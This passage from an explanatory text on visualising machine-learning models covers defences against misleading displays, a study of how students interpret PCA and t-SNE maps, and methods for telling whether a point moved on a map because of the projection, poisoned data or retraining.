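Fujiwara and colleagues propose showing several displays that react differently to the same change. For example, a histogram of each chemical measurement beside the wine map would have revealed the extreme value. This defence becomes impractical with 1,000 features, and extra displays make live monitoring harder. Hiding the inputs and outputs from possible attackers would also hide them from legitimate users. The researchers also recommend designing networks better suited to tables and publishing known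 weaknesses. They leave open whether people can reliably detect such attacks.

### Reading the chart and understanding the method

People can misread even an accurate map if they do not know how it was made. Xia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Model Literacy*, tested this knowledge separately from the ability to read a chart. They define "model literacy" as understanding how an analysis method works and how to interpret its output. Their study applied PCA and t-SNE to the same kind of wine data.

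The analysis covers 44 students, who answered 35 multiple-choice questions with four options each. For some questions, they only had to read a scatterplot. Others tested whether they knew how PCA or t-SNE works, and the rest required them to draw conclusions from a map. For example, one question showed two wines marked on a t-SNE map and asked what their positions revealed about their distance in the original data.

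| Questions | PCA | t-SNE |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a scatterplot | 97% correct (same questions for both) | |
| How the method works | 68% | 71% |
| Drawing conclusions from a map | 58% | 57% |

The students could read the charts almost perfectly but drew wrong conclusions from the maps more than 40% of the time. Those who knew more about a method did better on its maps, with a correlation of 0.65 for PCA and 0.45 for t-SNE, but were not reliably faster. The user studies with planted flaws also found that people could see a display clearly and still misinterpret it.

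The correlations do not show that teaching people about PCA would improve their conclusions, because some students may simply be good at both kinds of question. Only five questions tested knowledge of each method, and the answers to the PCA questions were not very consistent with each other. Xia and colleagues suggest that the correlation is weaker for t-SNE because its maps are more intuitive, but the tasks themselves may explain the difference, since the questions for the two methods were different and students took almost twice as long on the PCA maps.

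### Finding out why a point moved

A point may move between two maps because the projection, the data or the classifier changed. If a map places points using only their input features, the classifier cannot be the cause. Ma and colleagues' map places emails this way and uses the classifier only for the colours, so retraining the spam filter can change an email's colour but not its position. Other maps, like the ResNet-18 example, place points using features computed inside a network's layers, so retraining the network can move every point.

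The simplest check is to run the projection several times on the same data. If a point lands among different neighbours each time, its movement after an attack means little. For PCA, the analyst can also use the weights from the original data for both maps, so that an example whose features have not changed stays where it was. In *Visualizing stability*, Zabel, Hennig and Nieselt (2026) offer a more detailed check for t-SNE by calculating how strongly each input feature affects each point's position.

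The next step is to count neighbours without using the map. Suppose an analyst uses a map of a network's internal features to follow one training image through a poisoning attack. The table shows how many of the image's ten nearest neighbours stay the same after the attack in three hypothetical cases.

| On the map | In the input features | In the network's internal features | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
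| 3 | 10 | 9 | Projection |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | Data: inserted images lie close to this one |
| 3 | 10 | 3 | Classifier: retraining changed its features |

The causes can also occur together. To separate the effect of the data from that of the classifier, the analyst can pass the poisoned data through the original network. If the neighbours still change, the inserted images are enough to explain the change. Passing the original data through the network trained on poisoned data tests the effect of retraining alone. Because training is partly random, the analyst should first count how many neighbours change between two networks trained on identical data.

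The analyst also needs to compare the two models' scores for the image, because neighbour counts don't measure changes in the prediction. An image close to the decision boundary can change class while keeping all ten neighbours, and one far from the boundary can lose most of its neighbours without changing class.

These counts are less reliable when all the distances are nearly equal, as in Bergam and colleagues' 200-point example, because a little noise can change which points are nearest even in the original features. Adding noise of a plausible size to the data and counting again shows how many of the ten neighbours change by chance.
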